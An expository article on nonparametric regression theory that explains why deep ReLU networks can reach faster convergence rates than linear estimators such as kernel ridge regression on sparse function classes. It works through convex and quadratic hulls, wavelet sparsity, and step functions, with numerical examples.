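# When deep networks learn faster than linear estimators: convergence rates on functions built from a few localised features

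## The regression problem, the two kinds of method, and how learning speed is measured

Nonparametric regression estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements, without assuming that the function follows a formula with a few adjustable numbers. In removing noise from a photograph, for example, the input is a position in the picture, the output is a noisy reading of the brightness there, and the unknown function is the clean image. Statisticians have long used kernel methods for such problems. Neural networks now do better on many practical tasks with images and speech, and since 2017 theorists have asked for which functions, if any, they can prove such an advantage.

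Whether deep networks learn faster than linear estimators depends on the shape of the unknown function. Good kernel methods learn about as fast as any method can when the function is equally smooth everywhere. But when it consists of a few localised features, such as jumps, spikes or edges, networks have guarantees that improve faster as data accumulate. *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning* (Hayakawa and Suzuki, 2019) makes this comparison for some especially simple functions, and most of what follows uses its setting.

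### The model and its error

The data are n pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ) with

Yᵢ = f°(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ.

Here f° is the unknown function, each input Xᵢ is a point in the d-dimensional unit cube, and the noise ξᵢ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², independent of everything else. Hayakawa and Suzuki assume the inputs are uniformly distributed over the cube. Other authors allow any input density that stays between two positive constants, which changes the constants in the results but not the rates.

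An estimator is any rule that turns the n pairs into a guess f̂. Its risk is the expected squared distance

R(f̂, f°) = E ‖f̂ − f°‖²,

where ‖·‖² integrates the squared difference over the cube and E averages over the random draw of the training data. This is a natural yardstick, because a fixed function f predicts a fresh output with expected squared error ‖f − f°‖² + σ². The noise contributes σ² whatever the method, so only the distance to f° separates a good guess from a bad one.

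A method can do well on one particular function by guessing it in advance. To rule this out, theorists judge a method by its worst risk over a whole class of functions. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case risk that any estimator can reach, and the minimax rate is the speed at which it falls as n grows. The linear minimax rate is defined in the same way, but only linear estimators are allowed. When the risk is of order n^(−r), r is called the rate exponent, and a larger r means the risk falls faster.

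For functions with β bounded derivatives in d dimensions, the minimax risk is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)). *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) starts from this standard rate. A function of one variable with bounded slope has β = 1 and d = 1, which gives a rate of n^(−2/3). With the same β and ten input variables, the rate slows to n^(−1/6). The table converts exponents into sample sizes, with every constant set to one.

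| Rate exponent | Samples for a risk of 0.01 | Growth in data needed to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 times |
| 2/3 | 1,000 | 2.8 times |
| 1/2 | 10,000 | 4 times |
| 1/6 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 64 times |

An exponent of 1 instead of 1/2 thus reduces the number of samples needed from about 10,000 to about 100. Constant factors can make this estimate wrong when n is small. Schmidt-Hieber remarks that deep learning is known to beat other methods only on large samples, and suggests that fast rates with large constants might be the reason. A slow linear minimax rate means that every linear estimator does badly on some function in the class, and that function may change with the estimator and with n. A linear estimator may still do well on other functions in the class.

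### Linear estimators

A linear estimator predicts with a weighted sum of the observed outputs:

f̂(x) = Y₁·φ₁(x) + … + Yₙ·φₙ(x),

where the weights φᵢ(x) may depend on all the inputs X₁, …, Xₙ in any way at all, but not on the outputs. The word "linear" is easy to misread. As Suzuki (2018), in *Adaptivity of Deep ReLU Network for Learning*, points out, it refers to the outputs only; the prediction can be a very curved function of the inputs.

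The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a local average, shows this most simply. It chooses a bump-shaped function k and predicts

f̂(x) = Σᵢ Yᵢ·k(x − Xᵢ) / Σⱼ k(x − Xⱼ).

Suppose k equals 1 within a distance of 0.1 and 0 beyond it, and the data are inputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 with outputs 1, 3 and 10. The prediction at x = 0.15 is the average of the two nearby outputs, which is 2. Doubling all the outputs doubles the prediction to 4, since the rule is linear in the outputs. With the original outputs, moving the second input from 0.2 to 0.4 takes it out of the window and drops the prediction from 2 to 1, so the rule is nonlinear in the inputs.

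Kernel ridge regression is the standard linear estimator and the usual opponent of neural networks in this literature. It starts from a kernel k(x, x′), a function that scores the similarity of two inputs and thereby fixes a space of candidate functions. Within that space it minimises the squared error on the data plus a penalty of strength λ on the size of the function. The solution has a closed form:

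f̂(x) = (k(x, X₁), …, k(x, Xₙ)) · (K + λI)⁻¹ · (Y₁, …, Yₙ)ᵀ,

where K is the n-by-n matrix of similarities between the training inputs and I is the identity matrix. Everything to the left of the column of outputs depends on inputs alone, so the formula has the required shape.

Under this definition, a procedure is no longer linear if an analyst tries several values of λ and keeps the one that best predicts held-out outputs, because the weights then depend on the outputs. Wavelet thresholding, a classical method that estimates a function's coefficients and discards the small ones, is also nonlinear, because the outputs determine which coefficients it discards. It involves no neural network, so comparing it with deep networks helps show whether their advantage comes from depth or from nonlinearity alone.

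Very wide neural networks can turn into kernel methods. In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot and colleagues defined the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a network, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output at another. *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019) writes it as a sum over all the network's parameters of the derivative of the output at x times the same derivative at x′. At finite width, this kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the width goes to infinity, the randomness disappears and the kernel stays constant. If the training objective is squared error, the outputs then follow a linear differential equation with a known solution, as *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) explains.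 Apart from a contribution of the random starting function, such a network is a linear estimator. It cannot do feature learning, that is, adapt its internal representation to the observed outputs. According to the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), the infinite-width result needs a special parametrisation, and under the scaling of weights common in practice the initial kernel diverges as the network widens.

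### Networks and the empirical risk minimiser

The networks in the comparison use the ReLU activation, ρ(t) = max(t, 0). Each hidden layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix W, subtracts a vector v, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero. A final matrix maps the last hidden layer's output to a single number. Because ρ is continuous and piecewise linear, the whole network is also a continuous, piecewise linear function of its input.

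Hayakawa and Suzuki define a class of networks by four numbers: the number of hidden layers L, the width D of each layer, the number S of nonzero weights, and a bound B on the size of any weight. They also clip the output to lie between −F and F. Of the four numbers, S matters most. Schmidt-Hieber, who introduced this kind of analysis for deep ReLU networks, allows far more potential weights than samples, and in his results the number of nonzero weights acts as the model's effective dimension.

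The estimator is the empirical risk minimiser: the network in the class with the smallest average squared error on the training data,

(1/n) · Σᵢ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)².

The class contains every placement of the S nonzero weights, so finding this network means searching over which weights are nonzero as well as over their values. Hayakawa and Suzuki assume ideal optimisation, so that this search succeeds, but they acknowledge that practitioners train by stochastic gradient descent, which need not reach the global minimum.

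Schmidt-Hieber defines Δ as the expected difference between the training error that a method reaches and the smallest training error in the class. Δ appears in both his upper and lower bounds on the risk. If Δ is larger than the theoretical rate, the risk is of the same order as Δ, and the fast rate is lost. A small shortfall does not affect the rate, however. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, state their inequality for any network whose training error comes within the squared approximation error of the minimum. The theory therefore requires an optimiser that gets very close to the minimum, but it need not be perfect. Whether gradient training meets this requirement is a separate question.

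### Where the network guarantees come from

One inequality produces nearly all the upper bounds for networks. Let A be the distance from f° to the closest network in the class, and let V(δ) be the covering entropy of the class: the logarithm of the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover it, with distance meaning the largest difference between two functions at any input. Then the empirical risk minimiser satisfies

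R(f̂, f°) ≤ 4A² + C · ( (F² + σ²) · V(δ)/n + (F + σ) · δ )

for every δ > 0 at which the entropy is at least 1, where C is an absolute constant. Hayakawa and Suzuki take this from Schmidt-Hieber, although they noticed technical flaws in an earlier version of his proof and supply their own.

The first term is the approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data because the method cannot come closer to f° than the best network in its class. The second term is the error from choosing among many candidates with noisy data. Noise can make a wrong candidate look better than it is, but the probability that it does so by a given amount falls exponentially in that amount times n. With N candidates there are N chances for this to happen, so the largest expected error of this kind grows like (log N)/n. A network class is infinite, but a finite collection of balls covers it, and log N becomes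 the covering entropy. The last term is the error from treating all the networks in one ball as the same. Setting δ = 1/n makes it negligible.

As the network grows, one of the first two terms falls and the other rises, because a larger network comes closer to f° but a larger class has more entropy. For functions of one variable with bounded slope, a network with S nonzero weights can reach a squared approximation error of about S⁻², and its entropy is about S, ignoring logarithms and constants. The bound is then roughly S⁻² + S/n. With n = 1,000, this is 0.111 + 0.003 for a network with 3 weights, where poor approximation dominates, and 0.0001 + 0.1 for a network with 100 weights, where noise dominates. The two terms are equal at S = 10, where each is 0.01. In general they are equal at S = n^(1/3), which gives a risk of order n^(−2/3), the minimax rate for this class.

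Ou and Bölcskei reach the same rate without sparsity. They use fully connected networks of constant width and balance approximation error against entropy by letting the depth grow like n^(1/6). The approximation error shrinks like one over the depth squared, so its square is of order n^(−2/3). The entropy grows like the depth squared, which is n^(1/3), so dividing it by n also gives n^(−2/3).

That no method can do better follows from a separate argument about the class of true functions. Yang and Barron showed in 1999 that, for bounded classes under a mild condition, the minimax risk is of order κ², where κ solves

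κ² = (entropy of the class at radius κ) / n.

Functions of bounded slope have entropy of order 1/κ, so κ³ is of order 1/n and κ² of order n^(−2/3). A method is therefore optimal when its class of candidates approximates the true functions to within κ and has, up to constants, no more entropy than they do. Ou and Bölcskei turn this observation into a theorem that is not limited to neural networks.

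For sparse networks, the entropy bound in Hayakawa and Suzuki reads

V(δ) ≤ 2S(L + 1) · log( B(L + 1)(D + 1)/δ ).

The usual proof rounds each weight to a fine grid and counts the networks that remain. Each nonzero weight contributes the logarithm of the number of grid points, hence the factor S. Rounding errors can grow from layer to layer, so a deeper network needs a finer grid, which gives the factor L + 1. The width and the size of the weights affect the bound only through the logarithm. For example, networks with 3 hidden layers, width 20, 50 nonzero weights and weights up to 10 have an entropy of at most about 5,460 at δ = 0.001. Doubling the width raises the bound to about 5,720, while doubling the number of nonzero weights doubles the original bound.

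Even this small network needs well over 5,000 samples before the second term of the inequality becomes small, so the bounds describe how the error scales but are poor predictions of its size. Loose estimates of the network's entropy are not the main reason. Until 2024 the literature had only upper bounds on the entropy of such networks. Ou and Bölcskei then supplied lower bounds for wide and deep networks, which match the upper bounds up to constants for fully connected networks and up to a logarithmic factor for sparse ones.

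A rate exponent ignores logarithmic factors, but these can be large. Hayakawa and Suzuki's network bounds include a factor of (log n)³, which is about 330 at n = 1,000. Schmidt-Hieber thought the logarithmic factors in his own theorem were probably an artefact of the proof. Later work supports this for functions of bounded slope, where Ou and Bölcskei removed a factor of (log n)⁶, more than 100,000 at n = 1,000, from the best earlier bound for very deep, fully connected networks.

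### Localised features and sparsity

The functions on which networks pull ahead have a short description in terms of wavelets. A wavelet is a short, localised wave whose shifted and rescaled copies form a basis for functions. The simplest is the Haar wavelet ψ, which equals 1 on the left half of the unit interval, −1 on the right half, and 0 elsewhere. Its copies are

ψₖ,ₗ(x) = 2^(k/2) · ψ(2^k·x − l), with k = 0, 1, 2, … and l = 0, …, 2^k − 1.

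The index k sets the scale and l sets the position. At scale k there are 2^k copies side by side, each on an interval of length 2^(−k). The factor 2^(k/2) gives every copy the same total size, and any two copies are orthogonal, meaning their product integrates to zero. Together with the constant function 1 they form a basis, and the coefficient of each copy is the integral of the function's product with that copy.

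Take the function that equals 4 on the last quarter of the unit interval and 0 elsewhere. Its mean is 1, which is the coefficient of the constant function. At scale 0, the last quarter lies in the negative half of ψ, so the coefficient is −4 · 1/4 = −1. At scale 1, the copy on the left half of the interval meets only zeros and has coefficient 0. The copy on the right half equals −√2 on the last quarter, which gives −√2. All finer copies sit on intervals where the function is constant, so their positive and negative halves cancel. The complete expansion is

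f = 1 − ψ − √2 · ψ₁,₁.

The sum is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 on the last quarter, 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 on the third quarter, and 1 − 1 = 0 on the left half, as it should be.

The expansion stops so early because the jump falls exactly on a boundary between copies. If the function instead jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/3, exactly one copy straddles the jump at each scale k. Its coefficient has size 2^(−k/2)/3, and all the others at that scale are zero. The first ten scales contain 1,023 copies, of which ten have a nonzero coefficient. The mean and those ten terms approximate the function with a squared error of about 0.0002.

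All 1,023 coefficients of the straight line f(x) = x on those scales are nonzero. They are equal in size within each scale and shrink much faster than the step's as the scales get finer, like 2^(−3k/2)/4. At the tenth scale each is about 0.00002 in size, compared with 0.015 for the step's single coefficient. The step has only a few coefficients that matter, but some of them are at fine scales, where the line's coefficients are close to zero.

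In this literature, a function is "sparse" if a few large coefficients account for nearly all of it, wherever in the expansion they occur. The remaining coefficients need not be exactly zero. Hayakawa and Suzuki argue that real data are often sparse in this sense. Their best evidence is that a relatively small number of large wavelet coefficients can reconstruct a natural image well, which engineers exploit in compressive sensing. They also describe one person's speech and one artist's paintings as combinations of recurring patterns, but these examples are analogies rather than measurements.

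A sparse function can be described briefly only if we know which of its coefficients are large. For the step, the set of ten large coefficients changes whenever the jump moves, and only the outputs, not the inputs Xᵢ, carry information about where the jump is. A linear estimator must set its weights without using the outputs, so it cannot adapt its weights to the jump's location.

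## Why a linear estimator cannot exploit a sparse class

Hayakawa and Suzuki formalise the inability of linear estimators to adapt to a feature's location in a theorem about averages. They show that adding all averages of functions in a class to that class leaves the worst-case risk of every linear estimator unchanged. The average of two sparse functions is usually less sparse than either and may lie outside the class. If such averages are hard to estimate, every linear estimator must also do badly on some function in the original class.

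### The convex-hull theorem

The theorem covers affine estimators, which have the form

f̂(x) = φ₀(x) + Y₁·φ₁(x) + … + Yₙ·φₙ(x).

The offset φ₀, like the weights, may depend only on the inputs. Linear estimators are the case φ₀ = 0. Allowing a nonzero offset covers the infinitely wide networks of NTK theory, whose random initial function contributes a term of this kind.

The convex hull of a class F consists of all weighted averages t₁f₁ + … + tₖfₖ of its members, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The closed convex hull also includes the limits of such averages in mean-square distance. Hayakawa and Suzuki prove that, for affine estimators, the smallest achievable worst-case risk is the same over F as over its closed convex hull. The result requires only that the estimator's offset and weights have finite mean-square size.

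The proof fixes one affine estimator and looks at its error at a point x. Substituting Yᵢ = f(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ, the error when the true function is f is

e_f(x) = φ₀(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ·φᵢ(x) + Σᵢ f(Xᵢ)·φᵢ(x) − f(x).

The first two terms do not involve f, and the last two are linear in f. Now let the true function be a mixture h = t·f + (1 − t)·g, and keep the inputs and the noise the same. The error is then the same mixture of errors:

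e_h(x) = t·e_f(x) + (1 − t)·e_g(x).

The square is a convex function, so the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Errors of 1 and 3, for instance, average to 2, whose square is 4, while their squares average to 5. Hence e_h² ≤ t·e_f² + (1 − t)·e_g² at every x and for every draw of the data. Integrating over x and averaging over the draws gives

R(f̂, h) ≤ t·R(f̂, f) + (1 − t)·R(f̂, g).

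The right-hand side is at most the larger of the two risks, so this estimator's risk at any mixture of f and g cannot exceed the larger of its risks at f and g. Repeating the argument shows that its risk at a mixture of any finite number of functions is at most the largest of its risks at those functions. Each affine estimator therefore has the same worst-case risk over the hull as over F, so the lowest worst-case risk that affine estimators can achieve is also the same for both.

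Extending the argument to limits takes one more step. If a sequence of functions converges in mean square, a subsequence converges at almost every point, and so, with probability one, at every randomly drawn input. Fatou's lemma, a standard inequality about integrals of limits, then shows that the risk at the limit is at most the largest risk along the sequence. Hayakawa and Suzuki note that this step works for any estimator that depends continuously on the data, whether or not it is linear.

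The linear minimax risk over F is therefore at least the ordinary minimax risk over its convex hull. For sparse classes, the hull can be much larger than the class. The average of two step functions that jump at different places has two jumps, and averages of many steps can approximate a smooth ramp. A linear estimator has to estimate every function in the hull, while a network class only has to approximate the sparse functions themselves.

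### Where a nonlinear method breaks the argument

The smallest example has one observation, Y = θ + ξ, with noise of variance 1 and a true value θ that is either −3 or 3. The best affine rule is 0.9·Y, which has risk 0.1²·9 + 0.9² = 0.9 at both values. A nonlinear rule can return whichever of −3 and 3 is closer to Y. It picks the wrong value only when the noise exceeds 3 in the wrong direction, which has probability 0.00135. The squared error is then 36, so the risk is about 0.05.

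Suppose the noise is 0.5. If θ = 3, then Y = 3.5 and the nonlinear rule returns 3, with no error. If θ = −3, then Y = −2.5 and it returns −3, again with no error. But if θ = 0, the midpoint, then Y = 0.5 and it returns 3, an error of 3. The proof fails for this rule because the error at the midpoint is not the average of the errors at 3 and −3.

The nonlinear rule does better only because the class excludes values in the middle of the interval from −3 to 3. Over the whole interval, the affine rule still has a worst-case risk of 0.9, but the nonlinear rule has a risk of 9 at zero. No rule can bring the worst-case risk over the interval below 0.72, because the best linear rule for a single number in a symmetric interval has at most 1.25 times the worst-case risk of the best rule. Cai (2012) reviews this bound in *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation*.

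Hayakawa and Suzuki say their theorem generalises earlier work on estimating a single number that depends linearly on a function. For that problem, Cai and Low's *Minimax estimation of linear functionals over nonconvex parameter spaces* (2004) shows that the convex hull of the class determines the linear minimax risk. It also gives examples in which the class is a union of two convex sets and the worst-case risk of the best linear estimator does not converge to zero, although a nonlinear estimator converges quickly.

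On every convex class, the best linear estimator is within a factor of 1.25 of optimal when the target is a single number, but linear estimators can fall far behind when the target is a whole function. The convex-hull theorem cannot explain this gap, because a closed convex class is its own closed convex hull.

### Averaging the squares

An older result does explain it. Donoho, Liu and MacGibbon (1990), in *Minimax Risk Over Hyperrectangles, and Implications*, worked with the coefficients of a function instead of the function itself. In an orthonormal basis, such as a wavelet basis, the data become noisy coefficients

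yᵢ = θᵢ + ε·zᵢ,

where the zᵢ are independent standard Gaussian variables and ε² corresponds to σ²/n. The squared distance between two functions is the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients, so nothing is lost in the translation.

A simple linear estimator multiplies each noisy coefficient by a fixed factor cᵢ. Its error in coordinate i is cᵢ·ε·zᵢ − (1 − cᵢ)·θᵢ, which gives a total risk of

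Σᵢ [ (1 − cᵢ)²·θᵢ² + cᵢ²·ε² ].

For fixed factors, the risk is a constant plus a linear function of the true function's squared coefficients θᵢ². Adding averages of a set's members to the set does not raise the largest value such a function takes on it. We can therefore average the squared coefficients of functions in the class, take square roots, and add the functions with the resulting coefficients to the class without changing the worst-case risk. The enlarged class is the quadratic hull.

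Other linear estimators let one noisy coefficient influence the estimate of another. This cannot lower the worst-case risk if the class is orthosymmetric, meaning that changing the sign of any coefficient of a member gives another member. When the risk is averaged over all sign patterns, the cross terms cancel, and what remains is at least the risk of the estimator that keeps only each coefficient's own factor. The risk under the worst sign pattern is at least this average, so it is also at least the risk of that simpler estimator.

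An example in two dimensions shows how the quadratic hull enlarges a set. The ℓ1 ball of radius 1 is the set of pairs with |θ₁| + |θ₂| ≤ 1, which contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their ordinary average, (0.5, 0.5), is also in the ball. Averaging their squared coefficients instead gives (0.5, 0.5), and taking square roots gives the pair (0.71, 0.71). This pair lies outside the ℓ1 ball because its absolute values sum to 1.41, but its squares sum to 1. Other weights in the average give every other point of the quarter circle between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The quadratic hull is the full disc θ₁² + θ₂² ≤ 1, which is the ℓ2 ball of radius 1.

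The growth is much greater with more coordinates. With 10,000 coefficients, the ℓ2 ball contains the vector whose entries all equal 0.01. Its absolute values sum to 100, a hundred times what the ℓ1 ball allows. We now compare three sets, each contained in the next, with the noise level ε also equal to 0.01.

| Possible coefficient vectors | Worst-case risk, best linear estimator | Worst-case risk, nonlinear methods |
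|---|---|---|
| One coefficient is 1 or −1, the rest are 0 | 0.5 | at most 0.004 (soft thresholding) |
| ℓ1 ball: absolute values sum to at most 1 | 0.5 | at most 0.2 (soft thresholding) |
| ℓ2 ball: squares sum to at most 1 | 0.5 | at least 0.4 (any method) |

The best linear estimator multiplies every coefficient by ½. Shrinking the signal adds (½)²·1 = 0.25 to the risk, and the remaining noise adds (½)²·10,000·0.0001 = 0.25. The ℓ1 ball is the convex hull of the single-spike vectors, so averaging shows that the first two rows have the same linear risk. Extending this to the third row requires averaging the squares. *Total Variation Classes Beyond 1d* (2016) also moves from an ℓ1 ball to an ℓ2 ball to bound the risk of linear smoothers on functions of bounded total variation in several dimensions.

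Soft thresholding moves every observed coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, here 0.043, and replaces those smaller than this amount with zero. Its entries in the table come from an inequality that Cai reviews, which bounds the risk for m coefficients by

(2 log m + 1) · ( ε² + Σᵢ min(θᵢ², ε²) ).

A single spike, however large, adds only ε² to the sum. Thresholding exploits sparsity and does poorly without it. If all 10,000 coefficients equal 0.01, for example, thresholding sets almost all of them to zero and has a risk of about 1, twice that of the linear estimator.

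If the number of coefficients grows in proportion to the sample size, the linear risk in this example stays at 0.5, while the bound for a single spike falls like (log n)/n. Donoho and colleagues found that nonlinear estimators can outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor on sets of this kind. In regression, function classes usually restrict the coefficients at fine scales, so the linear risk falls with n, though it may fall more slowly than the risk of a nonlinear estimator.

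The quadratic hull also gives a nearly exact value for the linear minimax risk. For a single coefficient of size at most τ, the best linear rule has risk τ²ε²/(τ² + ε²), which is at most 1.25 times the minimax risk over all estimators. For a box, where each coefficient has a separate limit, these risks add up. Donoho and colleagues then showed that on a quadratically convex set, one that equals its quadratic hull, the linear minimax risk equals that of the hardest box inside the set. The linear minimax risk on the whole set is therefore also at most 1.25 times the minimax risk. Ellipsoids and boxes are quadratically convex, so a nonlinear method can gain little on them.

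Donoho and Johnstone (1998), in *Minimax Estimation via Wavelet Shrinkage*, combine these facts to show that the linear minimax risk over a class lies between the ordinary minimax risk over its quadratic hull and 1.25 times that risk. The linear minimax rate over the class is therefore the same as the best rate that any estimator, linear or not, can achieve over the quadratic hull.

### When each version applies

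The quadratic hull gives the stronger result, but it requires the set of coefficients to be compact and orthosymmetric in the chosen basis, and shrinking any coefficient of a member must give another member. The quadratic hull then contains the convex hull. Donoho and Johnstone prove their results for noisy coefficients, then transfer them to regression with equally spaced, fixed inputs, for classes of sufficiently smooth functions.

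The convex-hull theorem requires neither a basis nor symmetry. Hayakawa and Suzuki state it for random, uniformly distributed inputs, but the inequality for finite mixtures holds for each fixed set of inputs and does not require Gaussian noise. The random inputs matter when taking limits, because a sequence of functions can converge in mean square but fail to converge at a few fixed points.

Step functions show why the convex-hull theorem's weaker conditions are useful. If we reverse the sign of one Haar coefficient of a step that jumps at x = 1/3, the result has more than one jump. The class of single steps is therefore not orthosymmetric, and the quadratic-hull result does not apply to it directly. The convex-hull theorem does apply, and it gives a useful bound because the class is far from convex. Many Besov classes, whose functions may be smooth in some places and rough in others, are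 already convex, so we need the larger quadratic hull to show the gap between linear and nonlinear estimators.

### What cross-validation changes

Neither result fully covers kernel methods as people normally use them, because choosing the bandwidth, penalty or kernel by cross-validation makes the procedure nonlinear.

Suppose an analyst tunes by fitting M linear estimators to one part of the data and choosing among them with a separate, independent part. For any given true function, the risk of the whole procedure is an average of the M individual risks, weighted by the probability of choosing each candidate, so it cannot be lower than the risk of the best candidate for that function. Ordinary cross-validation uses the same data for fitting and choosing, so this argument does not cover it, but with only a few candidates the limit should be similar.

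Tuning can therefore adjust a linear method to properties such as the size or overall smoothness of the function. Suppose the spike in the example with 10,000 coefficients has height 0.1 instead of 1. Keeping the factor at ½ gives a risk of about 0.25, while a factor of about 0.01 reduces it to 0.01. An analyst who does not know the height in advance can greatly reduce the risk by choosing the factor from the data.

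Tuning the common factor does not locate the spike. For a spike of height 1, any given common factor has the same risk at all 10,000 positions, so ½ remains the best choice and the risk remains 0.5. A kernel with one bandwidth for the whole domain has a similar problem. Donoho and Johnstone describe linear estimators as smoothing the spiky parts of a function too much, the flat parts too little, or both. Moving a jump sideways leaves this compromise essentially unchanged as long as the jump stays away from the boundaries, so cross-validation cannot find a better global bandwidth.

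More varied candidates help, but the analyst needs many of them. With M linear estimators to choose from, at least one is the best candidate for 10,000/M or more of the possible positions, and its worst-case risk over those positions is at least 1/(M + 1). Ten candidates, each concentrating on a different tenth of the positions, could thus reduce the risk from 0.5 to about 0.09, not counting the extra risk from choosing among them. Matching soft thresholding's guarantee of 0.004 would take at least 249 candidates. In this example, where the number of positions grows with n, a fixed number of candidates cannot make the worst-case risk converge to zero.

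When a class consists of a few convex pieces, choosing among a few linear procedures can be enough. Cai and Low's estimator for this case uses linear procedures to test which piece contains the function, then applies a linear procedure suited to that piece. When estimating a single number, it reaches the minimax rate even where no linear estimator does. A sparse class in many dimensions has too many pieces for this approach, since each possible set of feature locations needs its own piece.

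Thresholding does not need the list because it decides separately whether to keep each coefficient. Donoho and Johnstone show that the result is a kernel estimate whose bandwidth and shape vary from place to place. The kernel includes a narrow component wherever the observed wavelet coefficient is large; otherwise it omits that component, and the estimate averages over a wider region. Donoho and Johnstone add that Lepski, Mammen and Spokoiny later obtained comparable minimax results for kernels whose bandwidth adapts locally to the data. Like these estimators, kernels re-fitted with weights learned from the outputs fall outside the linear class because the kernel itself depends on the outputs.

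## Step functions: the most extreme gap

A function that is constant apart from a few jumps is one of the simplest sparse functions. If the locations of the jumps were known, averaging the outputs on each piece would give a risk of order 1/n. The worst-case risk of a linear estimator falls no faster than n^(−1/2). Networks come within logarithmic factors of 1/n, which is why Hayakawa and Suzuki treat this as their extreme case.

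### From single jumps to bounded variation

Their class Jₖ(C) contains the functions on the unit interval of the form

f(x) = a₀ + a₁·1[x ≥ t₁] + … + aₖ·1[x ≥ tₖ],

where 1[x ≥ t] equals 1 if x is at least t and 0 otherwise. The starting level a₀ lies between −C and C, and the absolute sizes of the jumps sum to at most C. A member of J₁(C) has only three unknowns: its starting level, and the height and location of its jump.

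Averages of such functions can have any number of jumps. For example, a function that starts at 0, rises by 0.3 at x = 0.2 and drops by 0.5 at x = 0.6 is the weighted average of one that rises by 0.8 at 0.2, with weight 3/8, and one that drops by 0.8 at 0.6, with weight 5/8. For every k, any step function in Jₖ(C) can be written this way, with weights proportional to the sizes of its jumps, so it lies in the convex hull of J₁(C).

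Limits of these averages include functions with no jumps. The total variation of a function is the total distance it moves up and down as x goes from 0 to 1. For example, a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then falls to 0.5 has total variation 1.5. Let BV(C) be the class of functions with total variation at most C and a starting value between −C and C. Hayakawa and Suzuki prove that the closed convex hull of J₁(C) contains BV(C).

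The proof approximates functions by staircases. Suppose g increases from 0 to 1. The proof divides the interval into m equal parts and replaces g on each part with its value at the left end. The error on each part is at most the amount g rises there, so the squared error is at most 1/m times the sum of the squared rises. The rises sum to 1, so their squares sum to at most 1. The squared error is therefore at most 1/m, which can be made as small as desired by increasing m. Every function of bounded variation is a constant plus one increasing function minus another, so it can be approximated by replacing each increasing function with a staircase.

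For example, the straight line f(x) = x is the average of unit steps whose jump locations are spread evenly over the interval, because a fraction x of those steps have jumped by the point x.

### The linear bound

By the convex-hull theorem, the linear minimax risk over J₁(C) is at least that over BV(C). *Wavelet threshold estimation of a regression function with random design* (Zhang, Wong and Zheng, 2002) studies regression with randomly drawn inputs. Hayakawa and Suzuki derive from it that no linear estimator has a worst-case risk over BV(C) below c·n^(−1/2), where c depends only on C. The same bound, with the same constant, therefore holds for Jₖ(C) for every k.

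Donoho and Johnstone had earlier found this linear rate for a fixed grid of inputs. *Total Variation Classes Beyond 1d* reviews their result and lists running means, smoothing splines and kernel smoothers among the methods it covers. Hayakawa and Suzuki show that the bound holds even for functions with a single jump. Nonlinear methods can converge much faster on that class than on its hull, since the best possible rate over BV(C) is n^(−2/3).

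### A moving average at a jump

A moving average shows where the exponent 1/2 comes from. Suppose the true function jumps from 0 to 1 at t, the inputs are evenly spaced, and the estimate at x is the average of all outputs within a distance h of x. The expected estimate does not jump. It climbs in a straight line from 0 at t − h to 1 at t + h, so it is wrong by almost ½ right beside the jump and by nothing beyond a distance h. Integrating the square of this error gives a squared bias of h/6. The window holds about 2nh outputs, so the noise contributes a variance of σ²/(2nh). Ignoring the ends of the interval, the risk is

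h/6 + σ²/(2nh).

Widening the window blurs more of the jump but averages away more of the noise. The risk is smallest at h = σ·√(3/n), where it is about 0.58·σ/√n. With n = 10,000 and σ = 1, the window holds about 346 outputs and the risk is 0.0058, half from the blurred jump and half from noise.

For a function of bounded slope, the bias at each point is at most of order h, so the squared bias is at most of order h², and balancing this against the variance as before gives a rate of n^(−2/3). Near a jump, the bias has a fixed size over a region of width 2h, so the integrated squared bias shrinks only in proportion to h.

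Other weights can improve the constant but not the exponent. To see this, let the location t of a unit jump be random and uniform on the interval, and subtract the average of all these steps, which is the line x. The coefficient of what remains on the wave √2·sin(πjx) is √2·cos(πjt)/(πj). Averaged over t, this coefficient has mean zero and mean square 1/(πj)², and coefficients for different j are uncorrelated. The best linear rule for a coefficient with mean square τ² and noise variance ε² = σ²/n has risk τ²ε²/(τ² + ε²). Summing over all j gives

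Σⱼ 1/(n/σ² + π²j²) ≈ σ/(2√n).

Every linear estimator has at least this risk on average over the jump's location, and therefore at the worst location too. With n = 10,000 and σ = 1, this lower bound is 0.005, slightly below the plain moving average's risk of 0.0058. An estimator whose weights decay exponentially with distance from x achieves the bound.

### A network with four units

A ReLU network can produce an almost vertical edge wherever the data call for one. Choose a small width w and points a < b, and let

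g(x) = (1/w) · [ ρ(x − a + w) − ρ(x − a) − ρ(x − b) + ρ(x − b − w) ].

The first unit switches on at a − w, and g rises with slope 1/w. The second unit cancels that slope at a, leaving g at 1. The third unit starts a descent at b, and the fourth stops it at b + w, where g is back at 0. For example, with a = 0.5, b = 0.8 and w = 0.01, g(0.495) = 100·0.005 = 0.5, which is halfway up the first edge. Similarly, g(0.6) = 100·(0.11 − 0.10) = 1 and g(0.9) = 100·(0.41 − 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.09) = 0.

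The network differs from a true plateau between a and b only on the two edges. Each edge contributes w/3 to the squared error, so setting w = 1/n makes the total 2/(3n). As n grows, the number of units stays fixed and only the output weights grow, at order n.

Hayakawa and Suzuki use four such units to approximate a function that is zero on the left half of the interval and constant on the right half. A general theorem about sums of a fixed number of simple pieces then shows that the empirical risk minimiser over a suitable sequence of network classes has a worst-case risk over Jₖ(C) of at most a constant times (log n)³/n. Their lower bound for any method is of order 1/n, so the network is optimal up to logarithmic factors, while no linear estimator can achieve a rate better than n^(−1/2).

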